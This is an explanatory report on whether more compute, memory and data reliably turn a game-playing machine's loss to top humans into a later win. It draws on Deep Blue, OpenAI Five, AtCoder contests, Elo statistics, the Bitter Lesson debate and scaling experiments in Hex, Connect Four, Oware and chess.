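# Can more computing power, memory and data reliably turn a machine's defeat by humans into a later win?

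## What the claim says and how playing strength is measured

AI researchers have long tested their machines against strong human players, first in board games and later in video games and programming contests. Several of the best-known machines lost, and then they or their successors won. IBM's *Deep Blue* reports that the company's chess computer of that name lost a six-game match 4–2 to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the company's system OpenAI Five lost twice to top players of the team video game Dota 2, and OpenAI's *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that it beat the world champions on 13 April 2019. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model finished second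 to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in one division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly programming contest in Tokyo, and that an OpenAI system won both divisions a year later.

These cases suggest the general claim that a machine's loss to a strong human is temporary, because its designers can return with more computing power, memory and data, while the human can change only a little. Deep Blue's builders believed something like this in 1996. When Horgan (1996) interviewed them for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* three weeks after their defeat, he asked whether it was just a matter of time before the machine beat Kasparov easily, and everyone in the room nodded.

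In this report, a *rematch* is a second contest in the same game after a loss, even if the opponent or the rules change. A *reversal* is a later win by the machine, or by a successor from the same designers or field, in a contest that machines had lost to top humans.

"Temporary" is imprecise. In its strongest form, the claim is that every loss will be reversed. No finite record can refute that, since a human lead that has lasted forty years might end in the forty-first, so the claim is testable only with a deadline. Games in which perfect play leads to a draw, such as draughts, are also a problem for the claim. According to Wagner (2017), in *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games*, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved draughts in 2007, and their program Chinook can now win or draw against any opponent. However, it could only draw against a human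 who made no mistakes.

A more modest claim is that most losses are temporary. Testing it requires a list of machine defeats compiled without regard to whether the machine later won. Chess, Dota 2 and competitive programming are a poor sample because they were included above for ending in a win.

The weakest version of the claim is that a loss is weak evidence that humans will keep their lead. It makes no forecast. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the loss was if the human lead will last, compared with how likely it was if the lead will end. For most games both probabilities are close to one, since nearly every line of machines that ended up beating the best humans began with machines that could not. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*), and he would have done so even if no computer had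 ever caught up. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, the loss should hardly change anyone's opinion in either direction. People who cite the chess story tend to forget that weak evidence for a lasting human lead is not evidence for a coming machine win. The margin of the loss, and how it has changed since earlier matches, is probably more informative than the result alone.

### Narrow competitive tasks and the programs that play them

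The claim concerns narrow competitive tasks, meaning contests that have fixed rules and a clear winner and are easy to repeat. One of the two 2026 programming finals is a nearly pure example. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants worked on a single problem and could resubmit without penalty every five minutes, and an automatic test on fresh inputs settled the final ranking. Fixed rules let designers simulate the contest, a clear winner gives them a number to improve, and easy repetition lets them try thousands of times before competing in public. Schaeffer told Wagner that games offer "a nice, simple controlled environment" for such work.

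Tasks fit the definition to different degrees. Table tennis has fixed rules and a clear winner, but every rally takes real time and wears out the machine's parts. Rules can also change between contests, and a win and a loss under different rules are not quite comparable. OpenAI pointed out that its 2018 losses came in games without the last major restriction that had separated its earlier matches from what most professionals consider real Dota, and that a third party had supplied the line-ups of characters.

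Machines that play such games often use three techniques. The oldest is *search*, in which the program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told Wagner that a chess player has about 40 moves available at each turn. That makes 1,600 lines of play after each side has moved once, and more than 2.5 million after two moves each. No computer can follow chess to its end this way, so the program stops at some depth, scores the positions there with a formula (the *evaluation function*), and picks the move that secures the best score against the opponent's best replies.

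A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. In a board game, the input is a position and the output is typically a short list of promising moves and an estimate of who is winning, so the network can replace the hand-written evaluation function.

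In *self-play* a system produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that a system trained on a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas self-play data gets better as the player does. AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, combines all three techniques. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, describes how the network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the resulting games are used to train the network further. Training starts from random weights and can reach *superhuman* play, meaning play stronger than that of the best humans, without using any human games.

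### What each side can change after a loss

*Training compute* is the calculation designers use to build a system before it plays. OpenAI attributed its 2019 Dota 2 victories to eight times more training compute. *Test-time compute* is the calculation a system uses to choose its moves or answers during the contest. A chess computer gets more of it from faster chips or more time to think. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the 2026 programming system got more from a small piece of surrounding software built for the purpose.

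*Memory* is everything a system can store and consult, including tables of solved positions, caches of positions it has already searched, and the weights of a network. Data may come from human games or from self-play. Designers can also improve their methods, and the resulting gains at a fixed amount of computing power are called *algorithmic progress*. Physical hardware means chips for a chess program, and for a robot it also includes motors, sensors and batteries.

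Money limits some of these changes more than knowledge does. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that the 1996 machine used a 32-node parallel computer, even though there was a 128-node one in the same building, because using the larger one for the match would have stopped all other research there.

Designers seldom change one thing at a time, which makes reversals hard to interpret. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue roughly doubled in speed between its two matches with Kasparov, to about 200 million positions a second. Between the matches, IBM also improved the endgame databases, wrote a more powerful evaluation function and hired more grandmasters as advisers. We can't tell from the match scores how much each change contributed.

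A human can prepare, study the opponent and switch tactics, and within a single match that may matter more than anything the designers do. After losing the first game in 1996, Kasparov studied the program's play, found weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games. The Deep Blue team was allowed to alter the program between games but held back, Campbell told Horgan, because there was no time to test a change properly. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* (2018) describes something similar, with human teams trapping the bots in situations the bots could not handle. Over a year or two, the advantage in adaptability plausibly passes to the designers, who then have time to test changes and can buy a faster machine.

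### The Elo rating

To say how much stronger a machine has become, one needs a unit. Chess uses the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength that takes its name from its inventor, Arpad Elo, and many other games have borrowed it. Only differences between ratings matter. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player who stands *d* points above an opponent then has, per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

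| Rating gap (d) | Expected score of the stronger player | Expected result over six games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0–3.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 3.8–2.2 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 4.6–1.4 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 5.5–0.5 |

An expected score combines wins and draws, so it is not the chance of winning. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted a model to 7.67 million rated games. In that data, when White is rated 2500 and Black 2300, White wins about 69 per cent of games, draws 17 per cent and loses 13 per cent.

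Under the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player's rating changes after each game by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 10 for players who have reached 2400. With this constant, a favourite with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

*Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* puts an adult beginner at about 600 Elo and most grandmasters between 2400 and 2800, and lists the program Stockfish 16 at 3544. A top human can add little to a rating in a year. Horgan gave Kasparov's rating as 2800 in early 1996, and by the rematch it had reached a record 2820. Even a rise of 40 points would add less than six percentage points to a player's expected score against the same opponent. *Returns to compute*, the gains in strength from multiplying computing power by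 a given factor, are given here in Elo points per tenfold increase.

The formula is a convention that people have to maintain, and its predictions can drift from actual results. Milvang's earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments found outcomes that did not follow FIDE's published expectations, and in March 2024 the federation compressed its ratings to bring the two back into line. Ratings are also relative, and Jones notes that adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. A human's 2800 and a program's 3500 are therefore comparable only to the extent that games between humans and programs link the two scales. Such games provide little information once the gap is very large. FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735 points.

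The formula also assumes that strength is *transitive*. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then A must beat C more often than not. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, so Elo ratings for its three moves would be useless. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) points out that the formula requires more than transitivity, because strength must also add up. A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, so two such gaps in a row must give 3.2 times 3.2, or 10 to 1, which is the 400-point row of the table.

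Real results may not fit Elo's assumption that differences in strength add up. Suppose A scores 55 per cent against both B and C, while B scores nearly 100 per cent against C. A beats both opponents head to head, but B collects more points overall (about 1.45 per round against 1.10), so Elo ranks B first. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when strengths do not add up, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. This is a concern for machines, which often earn their ratings against other machines. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess. A superhuman rating therefore describes ordinary play against a usual set of opponents. The system may still lose to an *adversarial strategy*, which is play designed to exploit one system's particular errors and may be weak against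 anyone else.

### How little six games reveal

Chance can decide a short match even when Elo's assumptions hold. If two equally strong players draw 40 per cent of their games, the rate Milvang found in games with an average rating of 2400, each wins a six-game match about 40 per cent of the time, and one match in five is tied. If one player is 100 points stronger, the weaker player still wins the match about one time in nine and ties it about one time in seven. With the same draw rate and a rough 95 per cent margin of error, the winner of a match that ends 3.5–2.5 could be anything from 170 points weaker than the loser to 370 points stronger.

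People who test chess programs against each other deal with this by playing far more games. Ciarrochi (2006), in *table for detecting significant difference between two engines*, used simulation to find the score at which one program is probably better than the other, with a 5 per cent risk of error. That score is 75 per cent over 10 games and 57 per cent over 100. Deep Blue won in 1997 with 58 per cent, which would have needed somewhere between 75 and 100 games to meet the threshold. Kasparov's 67 per cent in 1996 would have needed a little over 20.

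At the time, Schaeffer and Plaat declined to conclude from the 1997 match that Deep Blue was better than the best human, and thought that Kasparov had played the better chess. In *How Kasparov lost*, the grandmaster Raymond Keene (1997) called six games too small a sample for IBM to declare victory and retire the machine. The same sample size problem applies to the machine's 1996 defeat, though it is raised less often. If Kasparov and Deep Blue had been equally strong in both years, with neither improving, a loss for the machine followed by a win would still have happened about one time in six. When Horgan asked about the next match, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, had said that a win "could happen next time even with the same machine".

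## Why a rematch should favour the machine, and where the argument can fail

Most people who expect a beaten machine to win later are counting on something more dependable than the luck in Hsu's remark, and Kasparov came to agree with them. *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), a review of his book, quotes him describing thousands of years of human dominance in chess, a few decades of weak competition from machines, a few years of struggle, and then machine superiority for the rest of history. He calls the period of competition "a tiny dot" on that timeline.

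The argument behind this picture has six premises:

1. A machine gets stronger as its designers give it more computing power, memory and data.
2. Designers can multiply those resources within a few years.
3. Designers can keep each improvement and copy it into later machines.
4. The human opponent improves slowly.
5. The contest stays the same.
6. Someone is willing to pay for another attempt.

The argument holds only if the machine's strength keeps rising with resources up to the level of the best humans, not just around the level where it lost.

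The machine's clearest advantage over a person is probably that it can keep and copy improvements. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. A grandmaster's pupils can't combine their learning this way. Deep Blue's designers achieved a similar effect more slowly. According to the writer Michael Nielsen, the machine's evaluation function used roughly 8,000 features of a position, many of them drawn from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost.

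If each of the six premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold only 53 per cent of the time. But strength in one area can offset weakness in another. For example, a new method can make up for slow chips, and a rich sponsor can make up for poor returns.

### How much more computing power parity takes

Suppose a machine scores a fraction *s* of the available points against a human. Turning the Elo formula around gives its rating deficit, D:

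D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

If returns to compute are G points per tenfold increase, multiplying computing power by R adds G × log₁₀(R) points. The machine draws level when this sum equals D, so the factor required is:

R = 10^(D/G)

A machine that scores 25 per cent has a deficit of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. The computing power needed to close that gap depends almost entirely on G.

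| Returns per tenfold increase (G) | Points per doubling | Compute needed for parity | Compute needed for a 200-point lead | Years to parity on a fixed budget | Years to parity if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 151 | 2.4 times | 6 times | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 242 | 73 | 6 times | 41 times | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 66 | 20 | 750 times | 760,000 times | 17 | 4.1 |

The top row uses the value Jones measured for training compute in the board game Hex. The middle row is close to an old rule of thumb for chess programs, about 70 points per doubling, as recalled in a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026). The bottom row describes a program that already gains little from extra speed. The table includes a 200-point column because reaching parity would only make the contest even.

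The waiting times are based on two trends in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The waiting times are rough estimates, because a chess program or a robot may follow neither trend. Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from increased spending, as training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. To reach parity in four years instead of seventeen, a team in the bottom row would pay well over a hundred times as much for its computing.

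Designers also find better methods, and the human may improve. If new methods add A points and the human gains H, the factor becomes:

R = 10^((D − A + H)/G)

If A is 100 and H is 20, the three parity factors fall from 2.4, 6 and 750 to about 1.7, 2.9 and 47. New methods therefore matter most where extra computing power helps least. In the bottom row, one good software release can be worth as much as a doubling of speed. Developers of the chess program Stockfish, for example, measured a gain of up to 20 points for version 17.1 over its predecessor. Human improvement also matters more in that row. If a champion gains 40 points, the computing power needed for parity rises by a fifth in the top row and quadruples in the bottom one.

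Better methods can also be counted as a saving in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, all implying that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly three or four each year. If better methods cut the compute needed to play a game at a given level threefold each year, the wait on a fixed budget in the bottom row would drop from 17 years to between four and five.

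The formula is only as accurate as the deficit entered into it. After a short match, the true gap could easily be 100 points wider than the score suggests, which would raise the middle factor from 6 to 16 and the bottom one from 750 to about 24,000. If a machine loses every game, its deficit cannot be calculated because the formula divides by zero. The true gap could then be 400 points or 2,000.

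### *The Bitter Lesson* and its critics

People who expect scale to win usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton on 70 years of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* concludes that general methods that can use more computation are "ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. The two methods Sutton has in mind are search and learning. They win, in Sutton's view, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computing power becomes available.

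Sutton describes a repeating history. Researchers build human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off and the built-in knowledge hinders it. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, after much early work on avoiding search. Sutton's other examples are speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced designed ones.

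All these stories are about competing research strategies. Sutton doesn't argue that a machine that has just lost to a person will win the next time, and the essay deals in decades, with no way to work out when any machine will win. At the current rate of chip improvement, the computing power that a fixed budget buys would grow about sevenfold in five years, enough for parity in the top two rows of the table, but only 1.5-fold in one year, which isn't enough for any row. The point about progress levelling off is bad news for some losing teams. If their machine depends on the approach that has stalled, more hardware may do little for it, and the eventual winner will be a quite different program from another team.

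Nielsen's main objection, which matters a great deal for a rematch, is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen also disputes the chess example, calling Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. For example, when a rook stood behind a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn and so open the file (the column of squares in front of the rook), the program gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an open file. Deep Blue's builders wrote that this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which the machine won. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a system built in 1997 on AlphaZero's principles would have lost badly to Deep Blue. That seems right given the computers of the time, and if so, designers facing a rematch in a year or two should use whatever knowledge they can get.

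A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People designed the front end of successful image-labelling networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. They also choose the network's structure and training procedure, and collect and label its examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. He is convincing about who deserves the credit, but his point does less to weaken the case for a rematch, because these people are working on the machine's side. Without them, though, a larger computer may not be enough.

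ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates two readings of Sutton's bitter lesson that are often confused. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, while the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Sutton's history supports the soft reading. Anyone who promises that the same program will win on a bigger computer is relying on the hard one, and even Sutton's later comments don't go that far. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton describes the Go program AlphaGo as "merely a scaling up" of the learning process behind an earlier backgammon program, but he also credits it with an innovation in search.

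More recent evidence is mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a language model with 104 billion weights needed a hand-designed reward to learn to check its answers and structure its reasoning, while a model with a trillion weights learned to do both without one. Kasparov, in *Garry Kasparov* (2017), recalls a similar change with data, saying that chess programmers who tried learning from examples in the 1980s had too few for it to work. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage over general ones as both grew. Building in symmetries may be something that keeps helping because they are exact, unlike a grandmaster's opinions about chess.

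Specialisation is different from built-in knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but adds that, although designers need to know less and less about proteins, they will still do better with a system that works only on proteins. Presumably a machine that plays only one game has the same advantage.

Sutton's examples are all fields where computation eventually won, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often it fails to. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

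### Where the premises can fail

The table treats returns to compute as constant, but in practice they shrink. *Doubling of time control*, a chess-programming forum thread by duncan, Laskos and others, reports results for the chess program Komodo over eight successive doublings of its thinking time. The first doubling added 144 points and the eighth added 51. One contributor fitted a curve to the results that gives 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings, with a ceiling not far above. If the curve is right, a machine at that stage could never make up 191 points by thinking longer. The table's factor of 750 is optimistic for such a machine, because it assumes that returns fall to 20 points a doubling and stay there. But the curve is an extrapolation, and Laskos later gave up making general statements about gains from doubling because they depend too much on the openings and the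 opponents.

A machine that regularly loses to a human must have better moves to find, so being close to perfect play, a common explanation for shrinking returns, can't apply to it. Today's best chess programs gain almost nothing from a doubling of computing power, according to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* lists the best program of July 2020 at a rating of 3558, about 700 points above Kasparov's 2851. The limit of perfect play is an obstacle to a reversal only in games that a careful human can draw, such as draughts.

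The more serious worry for a losing team is that its method has a ceiling. In Jones's experiments, every network's strength rose with training and then levelled off. The steady gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute appears only when comparing the best network at each level of compute. A team that keeps training the same network may therefore see no improvement, even in a game where more compute can bring large gains.

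Data can run out as well. The ICLR Blogposts essay notes that a program can generate game data by simulation and choose which situations to learn from, whereas people have to write text before a language model can learn from it. Sutton told Patel that language models scale "up to the limits of the Internet", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to get past this limit. Board-game programs already do so through self-play. Robots can also practise in simulation, but this helps them only as far as the simulated physics is accurate.

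In 2019, Brooks doubted the claim that resources multiply quickly. Some computer architects were then reporting that the time for computation on a single chip to double was going from one year to twenty. Epoch AI's more recent figures are more encouraging. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, although it barely moved until mid-2024 and then jumped with a new generation of chips. The two figures measure different things, and buyers can always purchase more chips. Energy is a harder limit for a running robot, which has to carry its computer and battery, than for a chess computer, which can fill a room in another building. Brooks put the computing in a self-driving car at about 2,500 watts and the human brain at 20.

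A machine does not always keep its improvements. Sutton told Patel that training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what it learned before, so a team that trains its program against one weakness may open up another. A company can also scrap the machine. Collins writes that IBM did this to Deep Blue after the 1997 match and did not make its logs available. Later programmers still had the designers' published account of how it worked. Copying a program also copies its weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a way to beat one copy can beat them all.

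A human player's rating rises slowly, but it measures results against everyone. Against a single machine that the player has studied, as Kasparov did in 1996, H in the formula may be far larger than the 20 or 40 points a champion gains in a year. More compute doesn't necessarily remove the errors such a player looks for. An Econlib essay summarises a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scale raises average performance but surprising failures persist. Gans was writing about language models used at work, but superhuman Go programs have also had surprising failures, which amateurs have exploited.

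The machine's advantage depends partly on the contest staying fixed. Kasparov told Business Insider that setting the rules gives a machine a perimeter, and that people are doomed inside it. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) adds that a program can win at chess by any trick it finds because the rules leave no loopholes, whereas a trick that meets a badly written target at work is useless. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) limits Sutton's lesson to stable conditions. It argues that scaling laws describe performance on the kind of data a system trained on, and that simple methods with good built-in knowledge can win when conditions shift. A change of rules between contests is such a shift, though organisers can also change rules in the machine's favour. In Jones's Hex experiments, each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, which gives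 an idea of how much more compute a rule change could require.

Finally, a rematch needs funding, and designers may have reasons for funding it that have little to do with the game. Kasparov came to think that IBM simply wanted to win, and the match was excellent advertising. A sponsor like that has no reason to continue after a victory, and may have none after an embarrassing defeat. If the funding stops after a defeat, the human lead stands until somebody tries again, and nobody can tell from the results alone whether the machine could ever have closed it.

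## Experiments that vary computing power and measure playing strength

Experiments can show whether more computing power would have closed a gap in playing strength, which match results can't. An experimenter changes only a program's computing power and has the different versions play each other many times. Because everything else stays the same, a difference in their ratings is due to computing power. The experiments also directly measure how much playing strength the added computing power provides.

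### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple but the game is difficult, and programs did not overtake people on large boards until 2020. Jones chose Hex because changing the board's size changes the difficulty without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron (a unit that combines its inputs into one number), and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Training runs also varied in length. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks during training and had the copies for each board size play one another, with 1,024 games per pair. Jones set the zero point of the rating scale at the strength of MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up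 to 9×9. The best networks played as well as MoHex. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, which is little by the standards of the field.

The best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern on every board. At first, extra compute made no difference, and the networks played no better than at random. Ratings then rose by 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until the networks played perfectly. The compute needed before ratings began to rise quadrupled with each extra row and column. On the 9×9 board, perfect play is rated about 2,000 points above random play, so going from one to the other takes roughly four tenfold increases in compute. A team whose networks still play at random could double its training compute, see no progress, and wrongly conclude that more computing power doesn't help in its game.

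Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned some key idea, but found steady progress. Results on the small boards also predicted results on the larger ones. If other games behave this way, designers could use small experiments to estimate how much computing power a rematch would take. Jones warns, however, that progress might be this smooth only in a game with such simple rules.

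During the climb, a network with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with pointing out a toy model that behaves the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, and two of them belong to A. A therefore wins two times in three. When A has *a* units and B has *b*:

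A's chance of winning = a / (a + b)

Jones suggests that Hex might work in a similar way, with each player holding a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute and the better strategy winning. Without evidence from other games, though, Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence. Even in Hex the match is inexact, because a tenfold compute advantage gives odds of ten to one in the toy model, or 400 Elo points, whereas Jones measured 500. At that measured rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins 70 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent in the toy model.

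Jones also varied test-time compute, the computing power used during a game. In training, each network examined 64 positions before choosing a move. Jones let trained networks examine between 1 and 512, and found that the same network played much better with more search, up to a limit. More training could also replace search. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until it was examining just one position per move. This surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Being able to replace search with training is useful for a rematch, because the clock limits search during a game but designers can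 train a program for months beforehand.

### Smaller returns in other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the exercise with two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and must rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. Neumann and Gros trained every configuration six times from different random starting points and rated 1,326 machine players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

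They describe the results with a formula that includes the toy model as a special case:

A's expected score = a^α / (a^α + b^α)

The exponent α measures how strongly an advantage in compute affects playing strength. In the toy model it is 1. Multiplying α by 400 gives the Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, so Jones's slope corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 in both of their games, or 220 points. The trend held almost until the programs played perfectly. It was also nearly the same whether Neumann and Gros averaged the six runs or picked the best one, so a team that trains only once could expect similar gains.

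Nobody knows why extra computing power improved play more than twice as much in Hex. Neumann and Gros suggest that the games may differ, or that network design matters. Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. If design is the reason, the benefit of a new computer depends partly on how well a team has chosen its method. Neumann and Gros also calculate that DeepMind's AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had much smaller networks than would be best under the trend they found. If that trend carries over to Go and chess, which are far larger games, networks up to 100 times bigger would have played better for the same training compute.

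A similar pattern appears in single-player games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they gave every program the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. A tenfold increase in training compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

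| Game | Source | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Compute needed to make up 191 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 0.70 | 2.4 times |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 | 6 times |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.60 | 7 times |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.59 | 7 times |
| Oware | Neumann and Gros | 148 | 0.56 | 20 times |

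The last column applies the earlier parity formula to a machine that scores 25 per cent. Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, appears in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Its figure is unreliable because the largest networks trained badly.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how far such trends can be extrapolated. They fitted a line to smaller training runs and compared its forecasts with runs that used 10 and 100 times as much compute as the largest of these. At 100 times, the forecast was about 80 points too high in both games, a fairly small error. In Craftax, however, the published ratings show that networks of the recommended size gained only about 120 points from the final tenfold increase, a little over half of what the line implies. The trend may be starting to flatten, but one data point isn't enough to tell.

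The Craftax run is still good evidence for what scale alone can do. It scored 54.0 per cent on the game's benchmark, where the best published result had been 20.6 per cent. It used a simple learning algorithm from 2016 and about 34 times as much game experience as the earlier record-holder.

### Games in which larger networks played worse

More computing power can also make a program worse. Neumann and Gros found that ratings in Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. They first suspected the input format, because their software gave the network the number of seeds as whole numbers instead of the yes-or-no values used for the other games.

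Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024) gave a more detailed explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They found the same decline in draughts and traced it to the positions a program meets in training. In all four of their board games, the frequency of positions roughly follows *Zipf's law*, a pattern known from the frequency of words. The second most common position turns up about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Networks fit the common positions best. In Connect Four and Pentago, these are mostly opening positions, because the number of possible positions grows with every move.

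Oware and draughts are different because captures empty the board. Many games end in one of a few nearly empty positions, so these become common too. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but a little further down the list more than 80 per cent come from the end of the game. Small networks can fit little beyond the openings. The larger networks also fitted the endings, where even a short search would have found the right move, and they evaluated the openings less accurately.

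The largest Oware network seems to have forgotten what it had learned about early positions. Its errors on them shrank, levelled off and then grew, while its errors on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros propose that the value of an opening changes as the program improves, whereas a nearly finished game has the same winner whoever plays it out. Earlier research had found that changing training targets can leave parts of a network inactive. The proposal fits the data but is still a hypothesis. Leaving late positions out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in draughts.

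A team that had lost at Oware might do worse after buying a bigger computer and training a bigger network. Other Oware networks that Neumann and Gros trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the game itself wasn't the obstacle. In a separate toy game with the same problem, large networks trained well once each new version had to beat the old one before replacing it. Chess and Go may be less prone to this problem because neither usually ends with a nearly empty board.

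Zheng and colleagues saw a temporary reversal of the same kind in Craftax. A larger network did better than a smaller one at one compute budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. They think the programs were switching from fighting enemies to the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon, and losing their ability to fight. During the switch, the larger network's extra capacity helped little, and the smaller network had trained on more gameplay for the same compute. An experiment that tested only the middle budget would have wrongly suggested that larger networks do worse in general.

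### Shrinking returns to search in chess

The returns in the table above concern training. Traditional chess programs get most of their strength from search, where each further increase in computing power adds less strength. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the online writer hippke (2021) had the program Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself that had half as much time per move. That copy then played one with half of that time, and so on through twelve halvings. Grouping hippke's results in fours gives the following returns.

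| Positions searched per move | Rating | Elo points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 747 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 81 |

The individual steps are noisier than they appear in the table. One halving reduced playing strength by 108 points and the next two by only 67 and 53. The smallest loss, 14 points, came from a match of 100 games, too few to distinguish that loss from zero. But the overall decline is much too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the forum results for Komodo.

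The gain from extra computing power therefore varies between programs for the same game, and for a single program it depends on how much computing power it already has. Starting from a very slow computer, Stockfish 8 would gain more from a tenfold increase than Jones's Hex networks would, but starting from a fast computer it would gain almost nothing. hippke mentions a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, whose gains stayed above 70 points per doubling until about 4 million positions a move, whereas Stockfish 8's fell below that at around 1 million. When readers of the post asked whether the gains shrink because of chess itself or because of where programmers put their effort, hippke guessed that nobody tunes a modern program for very small amounts of search.

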